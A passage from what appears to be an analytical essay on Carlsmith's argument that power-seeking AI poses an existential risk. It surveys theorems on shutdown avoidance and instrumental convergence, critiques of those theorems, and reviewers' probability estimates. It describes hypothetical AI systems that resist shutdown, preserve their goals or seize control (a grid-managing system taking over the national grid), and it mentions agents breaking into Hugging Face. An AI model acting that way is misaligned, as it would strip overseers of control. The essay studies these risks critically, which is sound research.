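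The most natural reply is that the robot was lucky, because with slightly different training it could easily have had one of the other goals. Thorstad answers with an example in which he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if the values were swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. If he could also blackmail or murder her, he would prefer a crime under 18 of the 24 ways to shuffle the four values, but having those extra options wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

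The same is true of training. Suppose developers' methods give a 49.5% chance to each of the two assignments that favor shutdown and a 0.25% chance to each of the other four. Most assignments still favor the hub, but 99% of the robots will shut down. In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) made a related complaint about *designer neutrality*. A theorem that assumes almost nothing about an agent's designers shows at most that they should use some judgment.

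Turner and colleagues largely accept this. They note that some shufflings may be much more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. If so, the difficulty comes from problems outside the theorems, such as the reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization described earlier.

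### Decision-makers that can be retargeted

The original theorems assume that agents act optimally, which real agents rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace this assumption with a weaker one. They consider any procedure whose choice depends on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function or a single number. The procedure is *retargetable* from outcome A to a set of outcomes B if some systematic change to the settings that produce A makes it produce B instead. If there are n such changes, and they never lead to the same new setting, at least n times as many settings produce B as produce A.

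A dial with six positions, only one of which selects A, satisfies this condition with n equal to 5, although it has no goals. A procedure that always selects A does not satisfy it, because no setting changes its choice. Many different procedures, including some that are far from optimal, can therefore tend toward the larger set of outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli argue informally that better training methods are also more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player collects treasure from different rooms. An early learning algorithm called DQN could not train an agent to leave the first room, whatever the rewards. A better algorithm might explore a few more rooms. An agent can get a key in the first room but has to leave to get a sword. If the key is worth more and the agent stays, switching the two rewards makes it leave. They speculate that real-world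 agents will also be retargetable once they are competent enough for some rewards to lead them to seek power.

The result in the game also depends on what the rewards are attached to. The agent has five possible first moves. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down the ladder. Shuffling rewards among the five *moves* makes climbing down best only one time in five, so most settings lead to death. Shuffling rewards among the situations the agent could *end up in* leads it to climb down and survive in most settings. Turner and Tadepalli think that agents that can be retargeted only over moves are less worrying but also less useful. This is reasonable, since people want AI systems that achieve outcomes, but it relies on a claim about how such systems will be built as well as on the mathematics.

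The follow-up answers the objection about optimality well, but it answers the one about motivational inertness less fully. It still relies on counting the settings that lead to power-seeking, and developers don't choose settings at random. A retargetable training method, which can direct an agent toward many different outcomes, makes power-seeking possible under many settings. But a developer could also use that flexibility to correct power-seeking by directing the agent toward a safe outcome.

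### Goals that survive training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the *training-compatible goal set* as the set of goals under which an agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behavior is compatible with both "reach the coin" and "reach the end." The two goals call for different behavior only when someone moves the coin.

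The trained agent then faces an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Its behavior in training didn't depend on the rewards of these new states, so swapping those rewards still gives a training-compatible goal. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent could keep revisiting makes carrying on best. If there are n suitable states, at least n out of every n + 1 training-compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown. That is at least 90% with nine such states and at least 99% with 99.

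This improves on the earlier theorems because it excludes goals that training would have ruled out, which meets part of Thorstad's objection. But Krakovna and Kramar turn the count into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal from the set at random. Arvan's argument from counting functions has the same gap. If training favors simple goals, or goals close to what the developers described, the fraction n/(n + 1) may be far from the true probability.

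The model's reward structure also makes shutdown unattractive. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. If γ is 0.9 and the agent could stay in another state from the next step onward, shutdown is the better choice only if its reward is more than ten times that state's reward. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative, so the agent never has losses that shutdown would end. They would like later work to relax this simplifying assumption, as well as the high discount rate and the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all.

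The theorem also requires that the agent never visited a shutdown state in training and cannot return from the new situation to any state it did visit. If a developer trained an agent to accept shutdown in thousands of different situations, the proof could no longer freely swap the rewards of those shutdown states. Whether this training would carry over to a new setting depends on whether shutdown in a hospital counts as the same state as shutdown in the laboratory. The modeler can decide that by definition, but only experiments can show whether a trained agent treats the two alike.

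## Whether the claim that AI will seek power is true by definition

Carlsmith's definitions may also guarantee that the systems he describes will seek power, even though we ought to find that out by experiment. We can check this by replacing each technical term with its definition and seeing what remains to be proved.

### Substituting the definitions

A system is not practically PS-aligned if it engages in misaligned power-seeking on at least one input it will actually receive. The claim "If developers deploy a system that is not practically PS-aligned, it will seek power in unintended ways" is therefore true by definition and uninformative. Substituting the definition turns it into "If developers deploy a system that will seek power in unintended ways, it will seek power in unintended ways."

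Only part of premise 4 is true by definition. The premise also claims that developers will deploy such systems and that the power-seeking will do more than $1 trillion of damage in total, and either claim could be false. Developers might recognize every faulty system and keep it in the laboratory, or the faulty systems they release might do nothing worse than the police robot that pins down a bystander.

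The shorter version in the abstract is harder to assess because "misaligned" could mean two things. Its premise 4 predicts that some "misaligned" systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. If "misaligned" means "not practically PS-aligned", power-seeking is again part of the meaning, and only deployment and scale need evidence. If it means the broader "not practically aligned", it includes the electrical grid system that only cuts off town B. Supporting the premise then also requires a reason to think that systems with ordinary faults in their objectives will seek power.

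Carlsmith's reason for expecting AI to seek power is his instrumental convergence hypothesis. In the full wording of his argument, this hypothesis supports premise 3, which already compares systems that would seek power with systems that would not. Premise 4 does not provide evidence of power-seeking.

### Why power is useful

Carlsmith writes that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, and that it "is so almost by definition". He defines power roughly as whatever helps with many objectives, so saying that power is useful for many objectives adds little to the definition.

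The definition doesn't specify which things have this property. Carlsmith treats it as an observed fact that money, computing power, infrastructure and social influence do. None of these would help a program whose environment consists only of a Go board. Something can also help with many objectives but not with a particular system's objective. For example, money is of little use to a system whose only objective is to switch itself off at noon.

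We also can't infer from the definition what a system will do. Carlsmith stresses that instrumental convergence is "not a conceptual claim, but rather an empirical claim", and he describes how it might fail. Training selects strongly against power-seeking that developers can observe, so it might leave a system with mental habits that steer it away from plans to seek power. People seem to have similar habits, since they rarely consider murdering anyone.

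He replies that murder hardly ever serves people's objectives, because most people are strongly opposed to it and would give up a lot to avoid it. He expects a person to consider murder much more often if it would consistently serve their objectives, as it might for a sociopath in a lawless society. This is a claim about psychology, and evidence could count against it.

Carlsmith also considers the objection that most people aren't especially power-hungry. Few try to start a billion-dollar company, he says, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. This supports his view that agents respond to easy opportunities for power. It also shows that a system could meet his whole definition of an APS system and still seek little power, because power is hard to get in its circumstances.

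### Building the prediction into the definitions

Carlsmith tried to build his prediction of power-seeking into his definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness. The prediction applies only when power would serve a system's problematic objectives and the system can recognize this.

Suppose ten companies each deploy an agent, and nine of the agents plan well enough to run a warehouse. Three of those nine would also take any power they saw would help them, while the other six would either overlook it or choose not to take it. A loose definition of agentic planning covers all nine, while a strict one covers only the three that would take power.

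| Definition | Agents that qualify | Predicted share that take useful power | Predicted number that take useful power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 9 | One third | 3 |
| Strict | 3 | All | 3 |
| Loose for counting agents, strict for predicting behavior | 9 | All | 9 |

Both definitions give the right answer if we use them consistently. The strict one makes the prediction certain, but only three companies have built an agent that qualifies, so premises 1 and 2 become harder to defend. The last row shows the result of defending those premises with the loose definition and predicting behavior with the strict one.

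A stricter definition cannot make the conclusion more probable, because every power-seeking agent that meets it also meets the looser one. Tightening the definition can only move the uncertainty into the earlier premises or leave out some dangerous agents.

Carlsmith's evidence for premises 1 and 2 mostly supports a loose reading. In 2021 he put the probability of premise 1 at about 65%. He expected strong incentives mainly because planning is useful for tasks like running a business or a series of experiments. He also counted cases where nobody wants planning but the cheapest way to build a useful system produces it. If the cheapest wood is flammable, he says, people who want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones.

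But he warned that it is risky to infer that AI systems will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. In 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played StarCraft planned at all, though one might have expected these tasks to require high-level planning.

His example of an automated chief executive shows how a useful planner might not meet the strict definition. One program proposes business plans, and another predicts their effect on earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of these programs has to be trying to raise earnings legally and ethically, but Carlsmith counts the combination as a strategically aware planner. Companies would pay for such a system, but it would seize power illegally only if one program proposed doing so and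 another failed to reject the proposal.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked on their plans for days, which is much stronger evidence for the loose reading than anything available in 2021. They are weaker evidence for the strict reading, because the main model was far less prone to such attacks in ChatGPT's usual setup. Perhaps power would not have helped the model in that setup, in which case Carlsmith's conditions were not met. If power would have helped and the model did not seek it, then good planning is not enough to predict power-seeking.

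### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad finds a similar gap in Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence. Bostrom wrote that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the two claims and adds a stronger one:

- Goal Realization: certain things would make agents more likely to achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
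- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad's unwillingness to rob a bank shows why these claims are different. Money from a bank vault would be just as useful to him as money from his salary, so its usefulness can't explain why he takes only the salary. He adds that very few people seek total control over humanity, partly because they would expect to fail but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

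If the "certain things" are power in Carlsmith's sense, Goal Realization is nearly true by definition. The other two claims depend on what else agents care about. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios tend to treat an intelligent agent as an optimizer with one overriding goal that determines all its instrumental goals, whereas evolved agents like humans have no single utility function. But having many goals doesn't make an agent safe, since a tyrant may also love music, his children and his country. Some of Thorstad's particular goals count against robbing the bank, which is why it is safe from him.

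Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less optimistic about people. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), they say that many humans would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Hardly anyone has ever had that opportunity, so both sides are extrapolating from how people behave with far less power.

Thorstad thinks the six-premise argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but his version of that claim may be stronger than the argument requires. It concerns a wide range of agents, while premises 4 and 5 concern only some deployed systems. Premise 5 also refers to the combined effect of those systems' power-seeking. A bank can fail because thousands of customers withdraw their savings at once, even if none of them wants it to. Similarly, many AI systems might each take over one function that people depend on, without any of them seeking control over everyone.

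Dropping "a wide range" makes the claim that AI will seek power harder to support, though. Instrumental convergence is supposed to support that prediction even when nobody knows what goals an AI system will have. If only unusual goals lead to catastrophic pursuit of power, someone has to show that training is likely to produce those goals.

### What it means to disempower humanity

The word "disempower" in premise 5 also needs a definition. According to Thorstad, Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that disempowerment could often fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who cite the same work, say it is especially plausible to call an AI takeover catastrophic if humanity loses control over its future, if all humans lose their rights and with them the capacity to lead flourishing lives, or if humans go extinct.

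Which of premises 5 and 6 is harder to defend depends on which of these outcomes "disempowerment" refers to. If it means only that humanity no longer controls its future, it could happen while AI systems run the world well and people live comfortably. Premise 5 is then easier to defend, but premise 6 needs an argument that this loss of control would destroy humanity's long-term potential. If disempowerment means extinction, premise 6 is close to true by definition, but premise 5 becomes a much stronger prediction. Loss of the capacity to flourish falls between these two cases.

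Thorstad points out that power in the formal theorems, roughly the average reward an agent could achieve with a random goal, matches none of Bales's three notions. An agent can gain this kind of power without taking anything from people. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives the example of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost any. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way. So even if AI systems seek power, concluding that they will disempower humans requires a further claim about conflict.

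### What follows from random goals

Goal Realization is open to dispute if "power" means something more specific than whatever helps an agent achieve its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asks which choices an instrumentally rational agent would favor if its desires were picked at random. He finds some general tendencies, including biases toward leaving less to chance and toward preserving one's desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options. But Gallow doesn't think seeking power is one of these tendencies.

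An agent can be biased against chance even if its values are random. Suppose it can choose outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin flip between C and D. If the value it places on each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, the coin flip will be its best choice only 29% of the time, compared with about 35% for each certain outcome. This is because the coin flip is worth the average of two random numbers, and an average is less likely to be very high than a single number is. This bias gives the agent no particular reason to want money or servers.

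Gallow warns that some definitions of "power" make its usefulness tautological. For example, power is bound to be useful if it means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without any downside. The convergence thesis is then easy to prove but, in his view, uninteresting. Real power usually has downsides, and this definition leaves out the question of whether the benefits outweigh them.

Tarsney replies that even elementary results of this kind can be informative. He considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and makes a series of choices before reaching a final outcome. Each position the agent could be in offers a set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, and the agent has more power when it can choose from a wider set. Tarsney then supposes that the agent's utility function is random, assuming that it favors no outcome in advance, that no pattern of preferences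 is impossible, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything.

For example, a lobbyist may be able to give any one of three cities a 50% chance of hosting the Olympics, leaving the others at 25% each. With a larger budget, she could raise her favorite to 60% and leave the others at 20%. Unless she is indifferent between all three cities, she is better off with the larger budget. Tarsney proves a general version of this result and three related ones:

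| What position X offers, compared with position Y | What an agent with random goals will do |
|---|---|
| All of Y's lotteries and at least one more | More likely to choose X than Y |
| All of Y's lotteries, with room to improve on them in every direction | Choose X with probability 1 |
| A copy of Y's lotteries with the outcomes swapped, and at least one more | At least as likely to choose X, but not always more likely |
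| A copy of Y's lotteries with the outcomes swapped, and room to improve in every direction | More likely to choose X than Y |

These results follow from his definitions, as any theorem does, but they have consequences for behavior. The lobbyist would pay something for the larger budget, or run a small risk to get it. The results also apply to more familiar goals. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had died, so survival gives it at least as many lotteries to choose from. Free information never removes a lottery either, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

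Real choices nearly always close off some possibilities, so the definitions may not rank the options. Tarsney proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose a company is filling a job from four candidates. One position lets an agent veto any candidate, leaving the other three with a one in three chance each. Another lets it raise one candidate's chance to one in two, leaving the others at one in six each.

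An agent that finds only one candidate unacceptable prefers the veto, because the other position leaves a one-in-six chance of getting that candidate. An agent that wants only one candidate prefers the other position, which raises the chance of success from one in three to one in two. Nobody can say which position gives an agent more useful power without knowing its preferences.

Tarsney thinks convergence is much more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty does not have to choose between a veto and an endorsement. But if AI systems operate in a complex world where no agent can hope for anything close to absolute power, and seeking power is risky, convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

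He concludes that there is some truth in the convergence thesis. He doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he accepts that an agent might be averse to seeking power. But he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

### Whether power promotes a goal

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarize his objection, an action promotes a goal only compared with some alternative, and extreme efforts to gain power generally don't promote goals better than moderate ones.

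Suppose an AI system that manages an electrical grid has the goal of keeping town A supplied through a storm. It has a 90% chance of success if it does nothing and 99% if it starts a backup generator. If it seizes control of the national grid, there is a 5% risk that people will notice and switch it off, and the town will then lose power. Otherwise its chance of success is 99.5%, which makes the overall chance about 94.5%. Seizing the grid therefore promotes the system's goal compared with doing nothing, but hinders it compared with starting the generator.

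Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that gaining power over humanity would be easy for a sufficiently superior system. In the example, if the risk of detection fell to 0.1%, seizing the grid would succeed 99.4% of the time, making it a better option than the generator. They also expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals. A system whose goal is to maximize pleasure can always use more resources, unlike one whose goal is to have fun tonight. A system might also seek power as well as using more direct means, just as people drink water but also look after their health in other ways.

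This last point holds only if the additional power is worth its risks. If the grid system has already started its generator, seizing more power at a 5% risk of shutdown would make it less likely to succeed.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument that seeking power would have few downsides for an AI assumes that the AI could dominate humanity. They are discussing artificial general intelligence, which they define as superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. An APS system can be much less capable. Their reply therefore covers fewer systems than Carlsmith's premises do, and anyone who uses it to defend the later premises has to show that people will build something much more capable than the APS threshold requires.

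They respond similarly to the objection that AI systems may run on competing habits that depend on context and may pursue no consistent goal. They expect a system that deserves the name "artificial general intelligence" to be able to plan, and they included planning in their definition. They also argue, without relying on that definition, that training selects habits because they are useful, so a system that can't plan might still acquire habits of seeking power. They describe the argument from convergence as credible but not yet established, and think that establishing it would require extensive empirical evidence.

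### The timing problem

Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes preserving one's own goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. They point out that an agent doesn't fail in this way merely by abandoning its goal. A stamp collector who loses interest in stamps and starts collecting coins isn't irrational for no longer buying stamps.

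Suppose someone offers a stamp collector a pill that would make her prefer coins. She can foresee that taking it would leave her with fewer stamps, and she still cares about that when she decides. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* therefore suspects that the dispute is only about words. The commenter worries about systems that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, whatever we call that kind of wanting.

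If having a goal means caring now about what happens later, an agent has an obvious reason, almost by definition, to protect its goal. If having a goal means having a current project, the agent can drop it without any mistake in reasoning. So the word "goal" does not by itself determine how a system will respond to an attempt to change its goal. Even if Southan and colleagues are right, they have challenged only goal preservation, which is one item on Bostrom's list. An agent could still want money or computing power for whatever goal it has at the time.

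### Adding assumptions about the world

Some defenders of the convergence argument accept that it needs more than the assumptions that AI is rational and its goals are unknown. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that wanting some power need not mean wanting it enough to cause human extinction. A country can seek power without destroying its rivals, perhaps because it places at least a little value on their people. They add that countries also deter one another, and that humans might be unable to deter vastly more powerful AI systems.

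Cappelen and colleagues suggest strengthening the argument by assuming more about the conditions in which AI systems will exist. People might constantly destroy these systems and replace them with better models, take the products of their labor, and frustrate most of their goals. Even a modest desire for survival or power would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe. They go on to ask how likely AI systems are to seek power and self-preservation, how likely humanity is to treat them very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. On this version of the argument, the danger depends partly on how people treat AI systems, which people can change.

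## How the boundaries between premises change the probability

To get a single figure from the six-premise argument, a forecaster estimates how probable each premise is if the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the estimates. The definitions mark where one premise ends and the next begins. Changing a definition sometimes only moves probability from one premise to its neighbor, but it can also change the final figure even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

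### Carlsmith's credences

Carlsmith published these credences in 2021. The last column shows how likely each premise was, on his numbers, to be the first false one.

| Premise | Credence, if the earlier premises are true | Probability that it and all earlier premises are true | Probability that it is the first false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (feasibility) | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 (incentives) | 80% | 52% | 13% |
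| 3 (difficulty of building safe systems) | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| 4 (more than $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5 (permanent disempowerment) | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6 (existential catastrophe) | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Most of his doubt concerned the first three premises. On premise 2, he wasn't sure that useful systems would need both planning and strategic awareness. On premise 3, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless systems actively deceived their testers. He also expected plenty of smaller failures before any that caused $1 trillion in damage, so premise 4 holds only if people respond badly to those warnings. He had not thought much about premise 6.

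He did not want readers to put much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

These figures are out of date, because Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022. Greater confidence in premises 1 and 2 cannot fully explain the change, because setting both to 100% gives only 9.9%. He must also have become more confident in a later premise or more worried about scenarios outside the argument.

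In 2023, after a panel of forecasters gave much lower estimates, Carlsmith wrote that he had become somewhat more skeptical of his own view but had not moved heavily toward theirs. In November 2025, shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the typical person there. That remark doesn't update his credences in the individual premises.

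### Moving the trillion-dollar line

For scale, Carlsmith notes that Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, the Chernobyl disaster about $770 billion, and Covid-19 about $16 trillion in the United States. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed the report, says $1 trillion isn't such a huge number these days and offers to use $10 trillion instead.

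Moving the line should not change the total. Suppose a forecaster accepts Carlsmith's numbers. She then believes that if premises 1 to 3 are true, there is a 26% chance (65% × 40%) that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. Almost any such takeover would do more than $10 trillion of damage, so it would count wherever she drew the line:

| Threshold | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
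| $100 billion | 80% | 32.5% | 26% |
| $1 trillion | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| $10 trillion | 52% | 50% | 26% |

The figures for the other two thresholds are invented, but premise 5 has to change whenever premise 4 does. If she lowered the threshold to $100 billion, raised premise 4 to 80% and forgot to adjust premise 5, her total would rise from 5.1% to 6.3%.

The total probability can also change if the line excludes some takeovers. AI systems might gain permanent control gradually, while the economy grows and nobody records much damage. Premise 4 would then be false, so the product of the six premises' probabilities would leave out this catastrophe.

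Soares expects few failures that do $1 trillion of damage without killing everyone, because he thinks AI capabilities could pass through that range very quickly. He puts premise 5 at 95%. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of revising his own figure for similar reasons. With premise 5 at 80% and nothing else changed, his total would be 10.3%. Their disagreement appears at the boundary between two premises, but it is about the world, specifically how fast AI will improve.

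### When "misaligned" changes its meaning

Suppose the same forecaster reads "misaligned" so broadly that premise 3 covers any lapse at all, however trivial. Hardly any heavily used system would have a perfect record, so she raises premise 3 from 40% to 90%. She leaves everything else alone:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.116

Her estimate has more than doubled, to 11.6%, but she hasn't changed her mind about anything an AI system will do.

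The mistake is keeping premise 4 at 65%, which was her estimate for cases where dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones. Premise 3 now also covers cases where the only difficulty is avoiding trivial lapses, which raises its probability by 50 percentage points, from 40% to 90%. If those added cases never lead to $1 trillion of damage, the chance that premises 3 and 4 are both true is still 40% × 65%, or 26%. The probability of premise 4 therefore has to fall to 26/90, or about 29%, which brings the total back to 5.1%.

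Trivial flaws that many copies share might sometimes add up to damage on that scale. If q is the probability of this in the added cases, premise 4 should be

(0.26 + 0.5q) / 0.9

| Probability of $1 trillion of damage in the added cases (q) | Premise 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 34% | 6.1% |
| 65% | 65% | 11.6% |

By leaving premise 4 at 65%, she assumes that systems with trivial flaws are as likely to cause a $1 trillion disaster as systems with dangerous ones. The table also keeps premise 5 at 40%, which is probably too high for the added cases, since people could contain those disasters more easily.

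Carlsmith doesn't seem to have made this mistake. His 40% for premise 3 would be surprisingly low if he were counting every trivial lapse. When he explains it, he discusses whether developers could remove many *tendencies* toward misaligned power-seeking, which suggests he had something more serious in mind. If so, his 40% and 65% are consistent. But his definition includes trivial lapses, so a reader who applies it literally to premise 3 and uses his numbers for the other premises will overestimate the risk.

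### The reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the report and estimate each premise. The philosophers were Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. The other reviewers included Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Soares, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda. Two reviewers, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment added the combined estimates of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

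All the numbers are percentages, and the totals are the reviewers' own, which do not always equal the product of their six estimates.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | Over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
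| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | None given | 2 |
| Software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
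| Computer scientist | Over 99 | 50 | None given | Over 80 | Far below 1 | Far below 0.1 | Below 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The highest total is more than three million times the lowest.

### Readings of terms and beliefs about the world

The reviewers could interpret the premises quite differently. The questionnaire that Aschenbrenner and others completed warned that some questions involved "imprecisely operationalized claims" and asked only for a loose sense of their views.

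There is some direct evidence that interpretation affected the answers. One superforecaster gave separate estimates for two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. As a group, the superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then. Both estimates can be right because the standards differ, but the probability halved when the definition changed. In his summary of the reviews, Carlsmith also notes that the computer scientist may have misunderstood premise 6.

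Soares openly replaced APS systems with AI systems that could reason long and deeply enough to reach what he called "the Scary Stuff", such as designing nanotechnology. He did not require strategic awareness, and his notion of planning was weaker than Carlsmith's. He acknowledged that this change might explain some of their apparent disagreement, partly because the deployed systems he had in mind were scarier. If so, his high estimates for the later premises apply to a different set of systems from Carlsmith's.

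Premise 2 caused a similar confusion years later. A critic complained that Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another reader replied that the premise requires strong incentives to build APS systems, which is a much more specific claim, and put it at about 90%. A third person offered to bet against that figure, with spending of $1 billion a year as the test. But the second reader had meant much larger incentives than that, at the time when APS systems become feasible. They could therefore have disagreed about the probability while agreeing on how much companies were spending.

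Comparing the reviewers on premises 3 and 4 together can reduce the effect of such differences. Wallace put premise 4 at 95% and the software engineer put it at 10%, almost a tenfold difference. But the engineer was much more confident in premise 3, so the chance that both premises are true is 28.5% on Wallace's numbers and 8% on the engineer's, less than a fourfold difference. We would expect this if the engineer counted more systems as misaligned. But the engineer was also optimistic that people would learn from early failures before a very large one, so much of the remaining gap probably reflects different expectations about what would happen.

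Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Premise 3 accounts for a factor of 400 and premise 5 for a factor of 80, while the other four together account for a factor of only about 7. In his review, Thorstad wanted a clearer account of agentic planning and a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence, so he may have understood some terms more strictly than Carlsmith did. But if he adopted Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3, his total would still be only 0.009%. No plausible reading of "misaligned" explains why he gave only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity even after they had caused $1 trillion of damage by seeking power.

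The superforecasters also differ from Carlsmith mostly on the later premises. They put premise 6 at 40%, while Carlsmith, who regards it as largely a philosophical question about what would be valuable, puts it at 95%. Using his figure would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%. Their estimates for premises 4 and 5 matter much more, because they imply a 1.25% chance that both are true, compared with his 26%.

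Differences in meaning could plausibly change a single estimate by a factor of two or three. If they doubled all six estimates, the total would rise 64-fold, nearly as much as the gap between Garfinkel and Lifland. But this would require a reviewer to read every term more broadly and never compensate with a lower estimate for a later premise. The reviewers' main objections also tend to be about when advanced AI will arrive, how well people will respond to early failures and how hard it is to correct AI systems. Different readings of the terms probably explain some of the disagreement among reviewers in the middle of the table, but little of the gap between those at the top and bottom.

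### Whether more steps lower the estimate

Soares thinks splitting the argument into so many steps made Carlsmith's total much too low. People who try to sound reasonably uncertain will give each of n steps a probability near 50%, so the product will be near 1 in 2^n whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Soares points out that Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two figures, about 4.4%.

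Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy and cites a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In 2015 Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination could fail. He gave Trump an even chance of surviving each stage, which put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at about 2%. Trump won it. According to Soares, forecasters like Silver overlook that whatever carries someone through the early stages will probably help in the later ones too.

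The same thing could happen with premises 4 and 5. Suppose companies and governments are equally likely to handle AI failures well or badly. If they handle them well, premise 4 has a probability of 30%, and premise 5 has a probability of 10% if premise 4 is true. If they handle them badly, the figures are 90% and 80%. Premise 4 is then 60% probable overall. A forecaster who averages the two figures for premise 5 will get 45%, and if she multiplies that by 60%, she will get 27% for both premises. The correct answer is 37.5%, because $1 trillion of damage would be evidence that people were handling failures badly.

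Correlations between premises can also lower the total probability. Wallace suspects that understanding an AI system's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build APS systems at all. If he is right, learning that APS systems are feasible should make a forecaster less confident that safe ones are much harder to build.

Carlsmith asked for the probability of each premise given the earlier ones, so a careful forecaster's product will be correct however many premises there are. The worry is that people aren't careful enough. Carlsmith agrees that this can happen but replies that some claims do require many things to go a certain way. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. It would be a mistake not to split that prediction up. In *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai*,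 a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he adds that leaving a claim whole can hide how much it requires.

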